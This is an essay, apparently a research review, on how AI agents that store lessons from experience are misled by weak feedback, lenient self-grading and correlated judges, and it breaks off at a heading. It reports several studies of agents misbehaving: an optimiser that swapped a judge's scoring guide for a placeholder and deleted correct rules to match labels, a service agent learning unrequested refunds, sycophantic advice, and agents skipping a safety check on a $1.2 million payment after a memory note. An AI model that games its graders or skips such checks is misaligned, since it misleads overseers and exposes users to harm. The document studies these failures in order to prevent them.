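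An agent that reasoned step by step reached agreement in 75% of its negotiations and scored 57.1 on the index, while the agent that Kong and colleagues designed to learn from deliveries reached agreement in 85% and scored 68.8. They conclude that the agreement rate is a poor proxy for value, but the five agents they compared rank in the same order on both measures. The agreement rate is therefore a reasonable way to rank these agents. It is of little use to an agent that wants to know which of its own deals to repeat, because good and bad deals both count as agreements.

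Learning from deliveries helped. Over twenty consecutive episodes, averaged over three runs, the learning agent's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that forgot everything between episodes rose from 58.4 to 65.2. That version can't have learned anything from earlier episodes, so its later ones must have gone better for other reasons. The eight-point gap at the end is therefore a fairer estimate of the benefit than the learning agent's fifteen-point rise. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and the same researchers designed both the simulation and the winning agent.

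The simulation also gave unusually good feedback, because it recorded every delivery promptly and without errors. A purchasing department has comparable records in its delivery notes, repair bills and complaints, but somebody would have to connect them to the negotiations that led to them, often many months later.

Final prices can mislead an agent in a different way. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had copies of one model, Qwen3-235B, buy and sell cars from each other. Each negotiation covered ten terms, such as price, model, warranty and delivery date, and each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered. In the 123 negotiations about a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either side proposed and had little to do with the buyer's or seller's weight on price.

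An agent that reviewed these deals would notice that low opening prices go with low final prices, and would store something much like the 30% rule, with plenty of data behind it. The pattern is real in these negotiations, but it doesn't establish the rule. The agents chose their own opening prices, so nobody knows how the same negotiation would have gone if the agent had opened differently. A human seller, or a different model, may also react differently to a low offer.

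Price also made up only 17% of what the buyers valued in these deals, while the model, interior, warranty and service package together made up more than half. When the two sides wanted different options on these terms, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, and sellers who gave way on the model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price. A buying agent that credited its good results to its opening offer would therefore miss most of the reason for them.

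Sellers could draw the wrong lesson just as easily. When Cosentino and colleagues told the seller what the buyer cared about most, the seller's reasoning showed that it had understood. Yet its average result fell from 0.45 to 0.40, while the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the worst acceptable deal and 1 is the best possible. The seller had mostly used the information to accommodate the buyer. It would see that it had understood the buyer and that the buyer had signed, and it might well store "find out early what the buyer wants" as the reason for its success.

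Also, only deals that close have a price. Suppose the packing machine is worth 10,500 euros to the company. An opening offer of 7,000 euros leads half the time to a deal at 8,500. An opening offer of 8,500 leads 80% of the time to a deal at 9,000. The lower offer has the better average price in the memory store. But if we include failed negotiations, the lower offer gains the company an average of 1,000 euros per attempt, and the higher offer gains 1,200.

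### Verdicts on research

In research, the most informative verdicts come from the very few people who know the question well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits and additional compute credits. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission, and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

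The agents would have found it hard to tell from the scores alone which of their decisions were to blame. They had done all the engineering without help and had proposed research directions close to those the original authors chose, but they made errors of judgement. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, and finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. An agent told only "rejected" might blame its code or its choice of topic, whereas the written reviews would have pointed it towards its data and experiments.

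But detailed criticism didn't help much during the work. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction. So an agent's ability to act on feedback limits what it can learn from its research, as does the quality of the feedback.

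Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. The researchers didn't test whether an agent would do better on its next project after reading the reviews of its last one, which is what matters for memory.

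Ordinary peer review is easier to obtain but much noisier. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed on a second round. If each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers, these figures imply that the second would accept about half of the papers the first accepted and about a sixth of those it rejected. An acceptance is evidence of quality, but a lesson such as "reviewers like this kind of experiment" would need many more papers to support it than most researchers write.

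### Signals that measure the wrong thing

More data can make up for random noise, but it makes things worse when the signal measures the wrong thing. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a paper on how agents that change themselves can go wrong, gives the example of a customer-service agent that learns from its memory of earlier conversations. The paper suggests that the agent may come to associate refunds with positive feedback, and then begin to offer refunds that nobody asked for.

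The agent's statistics may be sound in this example. Refunds do please customers, so further conversations would only make the agent more certain of that, but the ratings leave out what the refunds cost the company. The useful lesson may also take far longer to learn than the misleading one. If a refund raises the share of satisfied customers from 50% to 70%, the agent needs about 90 conversations with a refund and 90 without to be fairly sure of it, and it has the ratings the same day. If a refund also raises the share of customers who come back within a year from 50% to 55%, the agent needs 1,560 of each and has to wait a year.

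Advice has the same problem. It is easy to ask whether a person followed the advice, but in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues most participants followed GPT-4o's advice without gaining in well-being. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on the long-term effects of personalised models, discusses this trial alongside an experiment by Landes and colleagues, in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. Adoption therefore depends at least partly on how well the adviser argues. An agent that learned from adoption would become more convincing, which helps the person only if the advice is good. *Tailored to you* also describes research in which several language models gave more sycophantic advice than people did, flattering and agreeing more. Satisfaction ratings would probably reward that too.

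Well-being itself is a better measure, but it changes very little. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI well-being app for students at several institutions. Students with the app became slightly less lonely over time than those without it and felt a slightly stronger sense of belonging, with standardised effects of only 0.03 and 0.04. Both results only just passed the 5% significance threshold, and the trial measured many outcomes, so one or two could have passed by chance. Detecting even a 0.1 standard deviation difference between two groups with a single measurement takes about 1,570 people per group. An agent that advises one person about one decision has nobody to compare that person with.

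Another option is to have people rate answers later. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it. *RLHS* (2025) first shows them a simulation of what happens afterwards. For example, a shopper might like a confident recommendation but think less of it after learning that the product lacks the one feature they needed. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, models trained on these later ratings served users' interests significantly better than models trained on immediate ratings, and satisfaction stayed high.

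*RLHS* changes a model's weights rather than its memory, but the finding should matter for memory too, since storing the rating from the end of a conversation has the same weakness. The simulated future is only a prediction. It can remind raters of foreseeable consequences, such as the missing feature, but it can't show how a career change will turn out. The paper notes that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

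### Superstitious learning and the hot stove effect

Researchers who study organisations have described two ways in which experience misleads. In *Organizational Learning* (1988), Barbara Levitt and James March called the first superstitious learning, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about how their actions led to the result. Levitt and March thought the danger greatest when results hardly depend on what anyone does. In very good times, whatever an organisation does seems to cause its success, and in very bad times nothing it tries seems to work. The purchasing agent would face the same problem in a year when every owner of used machinery was desperate to sell, because any opening offer would appear to work.

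An agent can form this kind of belief even when it sees correct results. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot that had to put pens in a holder, and succeeded in seven of fifteen practice episodes. In four of those, the official success signal arrived while the agent was making a small late adjustment to a pen that already seemed to be in place. The camera images didn't show whether the adjustment had caused the success. The agent noted that "a late small intervention can precede success without proving its exact mechanism", but recommended such adjustments anyway. It then succeeded in only five of twenty test episodes, using these notes without further changes.

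The notes may not have caused the poor result, since the same model without them had succeeded in only three of the twenty. But the case still suggests that asking agents to express doubt may not solve the problem, because this agent expressed its doubt correctly and the advice that followed did not reflect that doubt.

The second account concerns actions that people stop taking. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. People who repeat what worked and drop what failed collect new evidence only about what they repeat. They will find out if an option they keep using is worse than it first looked, but not if an option they dropped after early bad luck is better than it seemed.

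The bias is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a hundred agents each try a tactic that works half the time, and each gives it up permanently if the first attempt fails. Fifty abandon it and keep believing that it never works. The other fifty keep using it and eventually learn that it works half the time. Their average estimate is therefore 25%, although every agent saw only correct results and none reasoned carelessly about its own record. More experience won't correct the average, because the agents who are wrong no longer try the tactic.

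The 30% rule could persist in the same way if one seller happened to walk away from a milder opening, even in a purchasing department that records every result honestly. Memory systems that turn failures into warnings, as the banking agents of Tablan and colleagues did, are especially prone to this error when a failure was due to bad luck. Those agents were protected because the feedback on their benchmark was always correct and the same requests came back.

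Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when learning is slower, less precise or less well remembered, because the learner then returns to options it would otherwise have dropped. If the hundred agents abandoned the tactic only when their first three tries all failed, about 12 would abandon it instead of 50. But more patient learners also stay longer with options that really are bad. Any rule for how much evidence a lesson needs before the agent follows it has to balance dropping good options too early against keeping bad ones too long.

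### What agents learn with the results hidden

An agent can also learn from what it observes during the work, and the robot experiments in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* allow a rough estimate of how much. Over twenty episodes on each of eight tasks, hiding the official results lowered the agent's mean score from 84.4 to 77.8 and its success rate from 73.8% to 65.0%.

That difference is too small for the experiment to detect reliably. By the formula for comparing two tactics, detecting it would take about 430 episodes in each condition, and there were 160. Each task also had only one series of attempts per condition, in which an early mistake in the notes could affect every later attempt. On some tasks the gaps were much larger. The agent placed utensils in their holder in 95% of episodes when it saw the results and in 45% when it didn't, but it inserted pegs in 65% of episodes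 with the results and in 90% without them.

The benefit of keeping notes is much clearer. On the four tasks in which the objects' positions varied, the researchers compared the last five episodes of each series with the same episodes attempted without such notes. Success was 35% without notes, 80% with notes written without official results, and 95% with notes written with them. Notes written without official results thus provided three quarters of the improvement. Detecting a gap as wide as the one between 35% and 80% takes only about 15 episodes per condition, and there were 20. Hiding the results did make the agent use about a quarter more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, in each episode.

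In those tasks the agent could compare each command with the camera image that followed it. In a negotiation, it can learn from the other side's replies in a similar way. A negotiation produces only one price, but it may contain a dozen messages that show how this particular seller reacts to a low offer, a deadline or a friendly question. Liu and colleagues' agent has a model read the transcripts of earlier rounds and imitate the opponent. Before each move, the agent drafts several strategies, tries each one against the imitation and chooses the one with the best simulated result.

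In two kinds of negotiation game, the agent improved significantly over repeated rounds compared with various other methods. It learned how the opponent behaves and worked out its tactics from that, so it never had to decide which of its past tactics had caused a good price. The agent has to face the same opponent again and know how much it values each possible deal, so the method would suit negotiations with a company's regular suppliers better than with the one-time seller of a packing machine.

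## Can a model's judgement or outside evidence replace the missing check?

An agent that can't wait for results can still ask another model to grade the episode, or look for evidence that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as a document that supports or contradicts something it wrote. How much this helps depends on how often the other model or the evidence is right, and on whether it is wrong in the same cases as the agent's own grade.

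### Error independence

In the earlier worked example, the agent's lenient self-grader left it trusting 54 right results and 16 wrong ones, so 23% of the results it trusted were wrong. Suppose a second checker, which also passes 90% of right results and 40% of wrong ones, reviews those 70 results. If its mistakes are independent of the self-grader's, it passes about 49 of the right results and 6 of the wrong ones, and the wrong share falls to 12%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the self-grader, it passes all 70 and the wrong share stays at 23%, even though the second checker is just as accurate as in the first case.

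Error independence is the condition that a checker's mistakes do not follow the mistakes of the grader it corrects. Asadolahi and colleagues combine it with the more obvious condition that the checker has to track the truth. Let u be the true value of an episode (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), r the grade the agent gave it, and v the checker's grade. The bias of the self-grade is b = r − u, and the error of the checker is d = v − u. A useful checker has

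a high corr(v, u) and a low |corr(d, b)|,

where corr is the correlation between two quantities over many episodes, from −1 to 1.

The reason for the second condition becomes clear when the agent uses the checker to correct its stored grades. Suppose it moves each grade some fraction α of the way towards the checker's grade. The remaining bias is

b′ = (1 − α)b + αd.

If the checker repeats the bias exactly, then d = b, and b′ = b for any α. The agent has asked for a second opinion and nothing has changed. More generally, we can split the checker's error into a part that follows the bias and a part that doesn't, d = βb + η. The variance of the remaining bias is then

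Var(b′) = (1 − α(1 − β))² · Var(b) + α² · Var(η).

Variance is the thing to reduce here because inflating every grade equally would leave the episodes in the same order. The harm comes from inflating some wrong episodes more than others. When β is 1, the first term stays at Var(b) and the second adds the checker's own noise, so the correction makes the grades worse. When β is below 1, the best choice of α removes

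(1 − β)² · Var(b)² / ((1 − β)² · Var(b) + Var(η)).

If the checker's noise is as large as the original bias, the check removes half of the variance at β = 0, a fifth at β = 0.5 and nothing at β = 1. A checker that shares some of the agent's bias can therefore still be useful, but its value drops quickly as the overlap grows.

An agent that knows its grader is lenient can't solve the problem by lowering every grade. If a right episode and a wrong one get the same grade, any adjustment based only on the grade will leave them equal. To tell them apart, the agent needs information about each episode beyond its grade.

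### Judges compared with retrieved evidence

Asadolahi and colleagues tested which checkers meet the two conditions, using the 300 factual answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had marked 144 of these answers as correct, but only 15 of the 144 were. The researchers had each checker grade the answers, then lowered the stored grade of any answer the checker doubted. Before any correction, the stored grades correlated with the truth at 0.22.

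| Checker | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the self-grade's bias | Correlation of stored grades with the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering the question again | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Haiku, as an adversarial judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
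| Panel of the three GPT models, averaged | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The larger GPT models tracked the truth better than the smallest one, but their errors also followed Haiku's more closely, even though a different company had trained them. Most language models probably rate the same answers as plausible. The panel didn't help because averaging only cancels errors that the judges don't share, and the errors of the two strongest judges had a correlation of 0.69. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even the best possible weighting of the three, which can't be found without the correct answers, reached 0.42 on truth and still had an error correlation of 0.30.

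The check against retrieved evidence did far better. It led Asadolahi and colleagues to lower the grades of 123 of the 144 trusted answers, and all 123 of those answers were wrong. Of the 21 answers still trusted, 15 were right. Lowering 123 grades at random would have affected about 13 of the 15 right answers. They also split the answers into three sets, chose a checker using two of them and tested it on the third, and retrieved evidence did best each time.

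I would expect much less from retrieved evidence outside factual questions.

Asadolahi and colleagues don't say what text the check uses, but a search on a factual question can easily return the answer itself, which effectively makes the check a verifier. A search can't do this for whether an essay persuaded its reader, because no document contains that answer. The measured error correlations overstate how much the judges copy Haiku's mistakes. Both errors are measured from the same true value, so two poor graders with nothing else in common would still show some correlation. The last column of the table doesn't have this problem, and it shows the same large gap.

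The judges in this test also relied only on what they had learned in training. A judge that can search the web or open the relevant files has the same advantage as the evidence check, so the comparison is more a test of where a checker gets its information than of whether it is a language model.

### How LUCID uses evidence on database questions

LUCID, the correction method of Asadolahi and colleagues, applies the same idea where there is no answer to look up. On the BIRD database benchmark, it flags an episode as probably wrong if any of these is true:

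- the query fails, takes too long, or gives different results when run twice
- the query returns nothing for a question that expects an answer
- the query filters on a name or value that doesn't appear in the question, which often means that the agent copied it from an unrelated episode

The method then changes the stored grade from correct to wrong. The episode stays in the memory store, and the agent later sees it as an example of what didn't work. None of this requires another call to a model.

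Of the 649 episodes that LUCID flagged, 90% were wrong, compared with about 46% of all episodes. This share matters because lowering the grade of a right episode does harm. If lowering a wrong episode's grade gains g on average, and lowering a right one's loses h, flagging helps when the share of flagged episodes that are wrong is above

h / (g + h).

If losing a good episode does as much harm as keeping a bad one, the flags have to be right more than half of the time. If it does three times as much harm, they have to be right more than 75% of the time. LUCID's flags meet both thresholds.

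LUCID raised accuracy from 53.8% to 55.7% on one ordering of the questions (95% interval for the gain, 0.2 to 3.6 points) and from 54.2% to 58.1% on the other (2.1 to 5.6 points). The method therefore probably helps, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The average gain of 2.9 points is larger than the 1.6 points the agent had gained from having a self-graded memory.

LUCID can flag mistakes but can't confirm that a query is correct. Many wrong queries run without errors and return a plausible table, so an episode without a flag may still be wrong. Similar evidence in other fields has the same limit. For research agents, Asadolahi and colleagues suggest checking whether a citation exists and supports the claim, whether separate sources agree, and whether the output has the required format. A report can pass all these checks and still address the wrong question.

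### How well do models judge writing?

An agent can look up the facts and citations in an essay, but the essay's quality depends on what readers think, and an agent without readers has to rely on a model's taste. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models predict what readers like. The researchers collected 2,480 pairs of short stories from a Reddit forum where people write stories to a given prompt and others vote on them. In each pair, one story had clearly more votes even though it was posted later and had less time to collect them. The researchers also balanced the pairs so that the winner was longer as often as it was shorter.

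The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the readers' favourite in 73% of pairs. Small open models did so in 56% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained on about 44,000 further pairs reached 78%, but training models to write out their reasons before the verdict lowered accuracy to 72%. That is a bad sign for an agent that learns by explaining to itself why a story worked.

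These are votes on stories written by people, but an agent has to judge its own drafts. Fein and colleagues had two GPT models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and one of their trained judges picked the best and the worst for each prompt. When 46 paid readers compared the two, they preferred the judge's favourite 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. The best off-the-shelf judge did no better than chance on these stories. Disagreement among readers limits how well any judge can do here, and the off-the-shelf models are now more than a year old. But the drop from 73% to chance suggests that a judge's score on human writing is a poor guide to how well it can choose between two machine-written drafts.

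A judge can also have a consistent preference, which doesn't average out over more stories. Before Fein and colleagues balanced the lengths, the longer story won in 65% of pairs, and a model trained on unbalanced data strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. An agent that learned from that judge would store the lesson "write longer", and each new story would seem to confirm it.

### Testing the judge on damaged copies

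If the judge is the weak point, an agent could test several judges and keep the best one, but that normally requires examples that people have rated. *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs an answer with a damaged copy, made for example by leaving out required content, adding an unsupported claim or inserting irrelevant material. The undamaged answer should be better in that one respect, so nobody has to rate the pair. The candidate judges, which are small programs that combine a model's scores on several criteria, each compare many pairs. The method scores each judge by its result on the type of damage it handles worst and picks the judge with the highest score, so being good at detecting omissions can't make up for failing to detect invented facts.

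For each task, the agent then writes a draft, the chosen judge identifies the draft's weakest point, and the agent repairs that point once. The agent delivers the repaired version only if the judge scores it clearly higher than the draft, and only an accepted repair can add a lesson to memory. Periodically, the method proposes a new judge and adopts it if it beats the current one on the damaged pairs.

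Xu and colleagues checked these decisions on a writing benchmark using Critic-7B, a separate model that had played no part in choosing the judge or accepting repairs. With the smaller of their two agents, the critic preferred the revision to the draft in 70.9% of the 158 cases the judge had accepted and 51.5% of the 309 it had rejected, counting ties as half. With the larger agent, it did so in 69.5% and 51.9% of cases. The judge can therefore pick out revisions that the critic also prefers, but it makes many mistakes. With the smaller agent, 33 accepted revisions scored lower than the drafts they replaced, and 132 rejected revisions scored higher than the drafts that were kept.

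The critic is also a model, and so is the evaluator behind the paper's main results, in which the method's answers beat the agent's unaided answers in 59.0% and 57.2% of comparisons for the two agents. The agent, judge and evaluator in those experiments all belong to the Qwen family, so shared biases could explain part of the agreement. The results on tasks with objective checks are therefore more convincing. On three sets of such tasks (following precise instructions, mathematics and programming), the method raised the mean score from 36.1% to 38.5%. With an ordinary judge, which was asked only for an overall opinion, the score fell to 35.2%. On open-ended tasks, revisions guided by that judge did slightly worse than unaided answers, winning 48.0% and 46.9% of comparisons.

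The most relevant result for memory comes from tests with parts of the method removed. On a set of difficult user requests, the full method won 58.3% of comparisons with unaided answers. It won 56.7% without stored lessons, and 50.8% with stored lessons but no repair of the current answer. Nearly all the benefit came from repairing the current answer, and the lessons added one or two points at most.

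In one failed repair from the records, the judge objected to a correct step in a mathematical derivation, so the agent cut the derivation down to the bare answer. The judge then rated the shorter version more correct and accepted it. Xu and colleagues point out that one such mistake can both spoil an answer and lead to a misleading lesson being stored, because the same judge makes both decisions.

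### What happens when an agent optimises against a judge

A judge's mistakes matter more when a system is searching for high scores, because the search finds the mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that rewrite their own instructions for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. In an early prototype, a model was assigned to revise a judge's instructions so that its ratings of code would be closer to those of human experts. The model replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the software couldn't read, so the software recorded a middling score by default. Because most of the experts' ratings were near the middle, the error went down, and the system kept the placeholder as its best version.

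In another case, a wrong label in the reference data led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules so that its output would match the label. Rewriting the judge's guide eventually stopped helping, and the only reliable gain came from constraining the order of the judge's output. Wahi concludes that a judge should advise, and that simple mechanical checks should be able to overrule its approval, but the judge should never be able to overrule the checks. This is one practitioner's account, based on test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so it is better evidence that such failures occur than of how often they do.

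A similar order of authority would suit the purchasing agent. If the three prices in its lesson don't match the signed contract, the agent should discard the lesson even if a judge finds it sensible. A match would mean only that the lesson has passed a test of its facts.

### Where self-judgement was good enough

Some agents seem to manage well without a better grader. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *EATS*, built a memory for an agent that answers questions about chest X-rays with the help of six specialised tools, such as one that classifies findings and one that locates them in the image. After each case, the model scores every use of a tool on five points:

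- whether the output was relevant to the question
- whether it added information
- whether it helped to tell possible diagnoses apart
- whether the agent's reasoning used it faithfully
- whether it was consistent with the final answer

The instructions tell the model not to judge whether the final answer was correct. For each new case, the agent sees the scores from up to three very similar earlier cases and uses them to choose its tools.

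Li and colleagues then replaced the agent's own scores with scores based on the correct answers and kept everything else the same. On 2,500 questions, the agent got 65.2% right with its own scores, 65.1% with scores based on the correct answers, and 64.0% with no memory. In this direct test, having the missing check made almost no difference. The self-scored memory also raised the accuracy of GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, from 83.1% to 85.7%, and it improved results on three other sets of X-ray tasks.

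Still, the memory improved results by only 1.2 points in the experiment that compared the two kinds of score, which left little room for better scores to help. Only a third of the cases had a similar enough earlier case to retrieve. In a separate test that split the questions into five parts, memory raised average accuracy from 64.0% to 65.0% but lowered it in two of the five.

ReasoningBank (2025) relies more heavily on self-judgement, because its agent decides whether each episode as a whole succeeded. Its developers reported gains from this. Song and colleagues found almost none, even with official results, but they used a newer model, which may have had less to learn from such lessons.

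Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) that their agent could improve its own written instructions without being given correct answers, by using the results of its actions, such as whether its code ran. They also warned that without either correct answers or such feedback, their method and a similar one can get worse, because misleading signals end up in the instructions.

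These results are compatible with the damage that inflated grades can do, for two reasons. The first is that the damage depends on how often the agent is right to begin with. The grader in the earlier example passes 40% of wrong results and 90% of right ones. If the agent is right 83% of the time, as GPT-5.5 was on the X-ray questions without memory, 8% of the results it trusts are wrong. If it is right 5% of the time, 89% are wrong. Asadolahi and colleagues don't dispute ReasoningBank's gains, but they make a similar point about it.

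The other reason is what the agent has to judge. An agent can see in its own record whether a tool returned garbled text or told it something new, so it has evidence for those grades. The record often doesn't show whether the whole episode succeeded. Even the X-ray scores mix these two kinds of judgement, since a tool that was right loses points for disagreeing with the agent's wrong final answer. An agent that writes or negotiates can also see whether a source contained what it was looking for or whether a seller answered a question, but not whether the essay convinced anyone or whether the seller would have accepted a lower price.

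### Testing parts of the purchasing lesson

So an agent with no check on a whole lesson may still be able to check parts of it. The rule "always open 30% below the asking price" contains or implies several separate claims:

| Claim | What could test it |
|---|---|
| The seller asked for 10,000 euros, the agent offered 7,000, and they settled on 8,500 | The messages and the signed contract |
| 8,500 euros was a good price | Listings and old invoices for similar machines |
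| The low opening brought the price down | Repeated negotiations that differ only in the opening, which this seller won't offer |
| The same opening works with every seller | Earlier deals, which can refute the claim but can't prove it |

The simplest test is a lookup that only reads, such as searching the company's invoices or opening the original messages. It can't offend a seller or change a price, so the agent can do it before storing anything. Errors in the records are also unlikely to match the agent's own, since whoever wrote the invoice had no stake in the lesson. If similar machines have been selling for 8,000, the company was wrong to be satisfied with the price, and the agent has learned this without feedback from the seller. But if they have been selling for 9,500, the lookup supports only the claim that the price was good, not an explanation of why.

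Old invoices can also help test the claim about causes, though only weakly. Purchasing staff presumably made milder opening offers before the agent took over, so their deals provide a comparison that the agent's memory lacks. A difference in price wouldn't prove that the opening caused it, because the staff may have had a reason to open mildly, such as the seller having other buyers. One old deal in which a seller walked away from a low offer would refute "always".

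Repeating the work before writing a lesson separates bad luck from a bad method. A tool that works 90% of the time fails three times in a row once in 1,000 attempts, while one that works half of the time fails three times in a row once in eight. An agent that retried twice after a failure would therefore blame far fewer good tools. But repetition can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time, and it requires a task that stays the same. The agent could instead practise on a model that imitates the seller, as Liu and colleagues' agent does, but the result depends on the lowest price the imitation will accept, and the real seller keeps his hidden.

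The agent can also write the lesson several times from the same record, perhaps ten, and store only the parts that appear in nearly every version, a form of self-consistency check. In the comparison by Asadolahi and colleagues, answering the question again cast doubt on 81 of the 144 trusted answers, including 4 of the 15 right ones. The share of right answers among those that remained rose from 10% to 17%, so five in six were still wrong.

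Self-consistency should work better on some errors than on others. If the model made up a cause on the spot, the cause will probably differ from one attempt to the next, so the check would remove it, as long as each attempt starts without the earlier notes. With those notes in view, the model may copy them, as the Reflexion agents often did. But a belief from the model's training will come back every time. Books about negotiation often advise starting with a low offer, so the purchasing agent might well write the 30% rule in all ten versions, whatever happened with the packing machine.

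## When is it better to store no lesson?

After searching the old invoices, the purchasing agent still can't confirm that the low opening offer brought the price down. The simplest response is to leave the claim out of the memory store. Whether that is wise depends on how likely the claim is to be right, how much it would help if right, and how much harm it would do if wrong.

### The break-even rule

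Suppose a right lesson raises the agent's success rate by g percentage points on each task where the agent uses it, and a wrong one lowers it by h points. If the lesson is right with probability p, the average effect per use is

p·g − (1 − p)·h.

This is positive when

p > h / (g + h).

If a right lesson raises an agent's performance by 5 points and a wrong one lowers it by 10, the agent should store a lesson only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. A wrong lesson can plausibly hurt more than a right one helps, because it overrides the general competence the agent would otherwise rely on. *Learning When to Remember*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, adds that people can see and flag a wrong answer, while a wrong memory stays in the prompt and biases every later step unnoticed.

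The agent doesn't know p, but it can work it out from how lenient its grader is. Suppose half of all candidate lessons are right and the grader accepts 90% of the right ones:

| Leniency | Share of accepted lessons that are right | Average effect per use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | +3.5 points |
| 0.40 | 69% | +0.4 points |
| 0.45 | 67% | 0 |
| 0.54 | 62.5% | −0.6 points |

At a leniency of 0.40, the agent does only slightly better by storing what its grader accepts than by storing nothing, and at 0.54 it should store nothing. All the inputs are illustrative, but two of the models that graded their own factual answers had leniencies close to these two values. I know of no measurement of g or h for negotiation or advice.

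The share of candidates that are right matters as much as the grader. If c is that share and s is the share of right lessons that the grader accepts, storing pays only when the leniency is below

(c / (1 − c)) · s · (g / h).

The limit is 0.45 when c is 50%, as in the table, and 0.19 when c is 30%, which is well below any leniency reported earlier for self-grades. An agent that guesses causes from single negotiations may well be right less than half the time, so storing no causal lessons is a reasonable default for it.

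### Repeated use and harm that can't be undone

Using a lesson fifty times instead of once multiplies the gain or the loss by fifty, but it doesn't move the threshold as long as right and wrong lessons get used equally often. Often they don't. If the agent uses a right lesson n times and a wrong one m times, the threshold becomes

m·h / (n·g + m·h).

An agent that can easily check its lessons might drop a wrong one after ten uses and keep a right one for fifty. With the same g and h, the threshold is then only 29%, so the agent can try doubtful lessons. Without a way to check, nothing prompts the agent to drop the wrong lesson, and the threshold goes back to 67%. It can go higher because wrong lessons are often too broad and so fit more tasks. If the agent uses wrong lessons twice as often as right ones, the threshold is 80%.

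Harm that can't be undone raises h directly. Suppose the 30% rule saves 250 euros per purchase if it is right and costs 500 if it is wrong, which gives the same 67% threshold. Now suppose that, if the rule is wrong, each low opening also has a 2% chance of driving away a supplier worth 25,000 euros to the company. That adds an average of 500 euros per purchase to the cost of a wrong rule and raises the threshold to 80%. Over fifty purchases, a wrong rule would have a 64% chance of driving away at least one such supplier, and deleting the rule wouldn't bring the supplier back.

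How much harm a lesson does also depends on which tasks it is applied to. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had agents carry out small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note about this. A fresh session of the same model then received the note and a simulated high-stakes task in which a check would have revealed a problem, such as a $1.2 million payment run going to an unverified account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the check in fewer than 1% of episodes on average. With the notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

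Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out harm, so these rates don't predict how often harm would occur in ordinary use. But nothing had gone wrong in the original chores, and a grader that judged only the chore would have had no reason to reject the note. An agent's estimate of h can therefore be far too low if it is based on the task that produced the lesson.

### Storage rules that allow for nothing

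Some memory systems already make it easy to store nothing. *Beyond Self-Reflection*, a 2026 framework for learning from experience, instructs the model that selects memories to accept between zero and five, and to prefer none to mediocre ones. A candidate memory must rest on evidence from the record and change how the agent would handle similar tasks. *MemGuard* (2026) rejects any candidate that doesn't cite a specific passage in the record as evidence.

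These rules filter out invented facts and vague advice, but the 30% rule would probably pass both. It is specific, it would change the agent's behaviour, and the agent can cite the three prices to support it. The cited passage shows only that the deal happened, not that the rule is right.

Counting how often an agent arrives at the same lesson is not a reliable test either. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system at IBM that merges similar lessons and records how many episodes produced each one. One frequently derived lesson was to keep loading pages of a list until one held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app's default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had solved without memory. The researchers had to correct the lesson by hand.

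A stricter filter also rejects correct lessons. The agent can lose fewer of them by treating different kinds of statement differently. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) argues that a single confidence threshold can be a poor default when confidence means different things for different kinds of statement. The purchasing agent could therefore store observed facts freely but not store its claims about causes, since its confidence in those may rest only on a plausible story.

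### Keeping the record without a lesson

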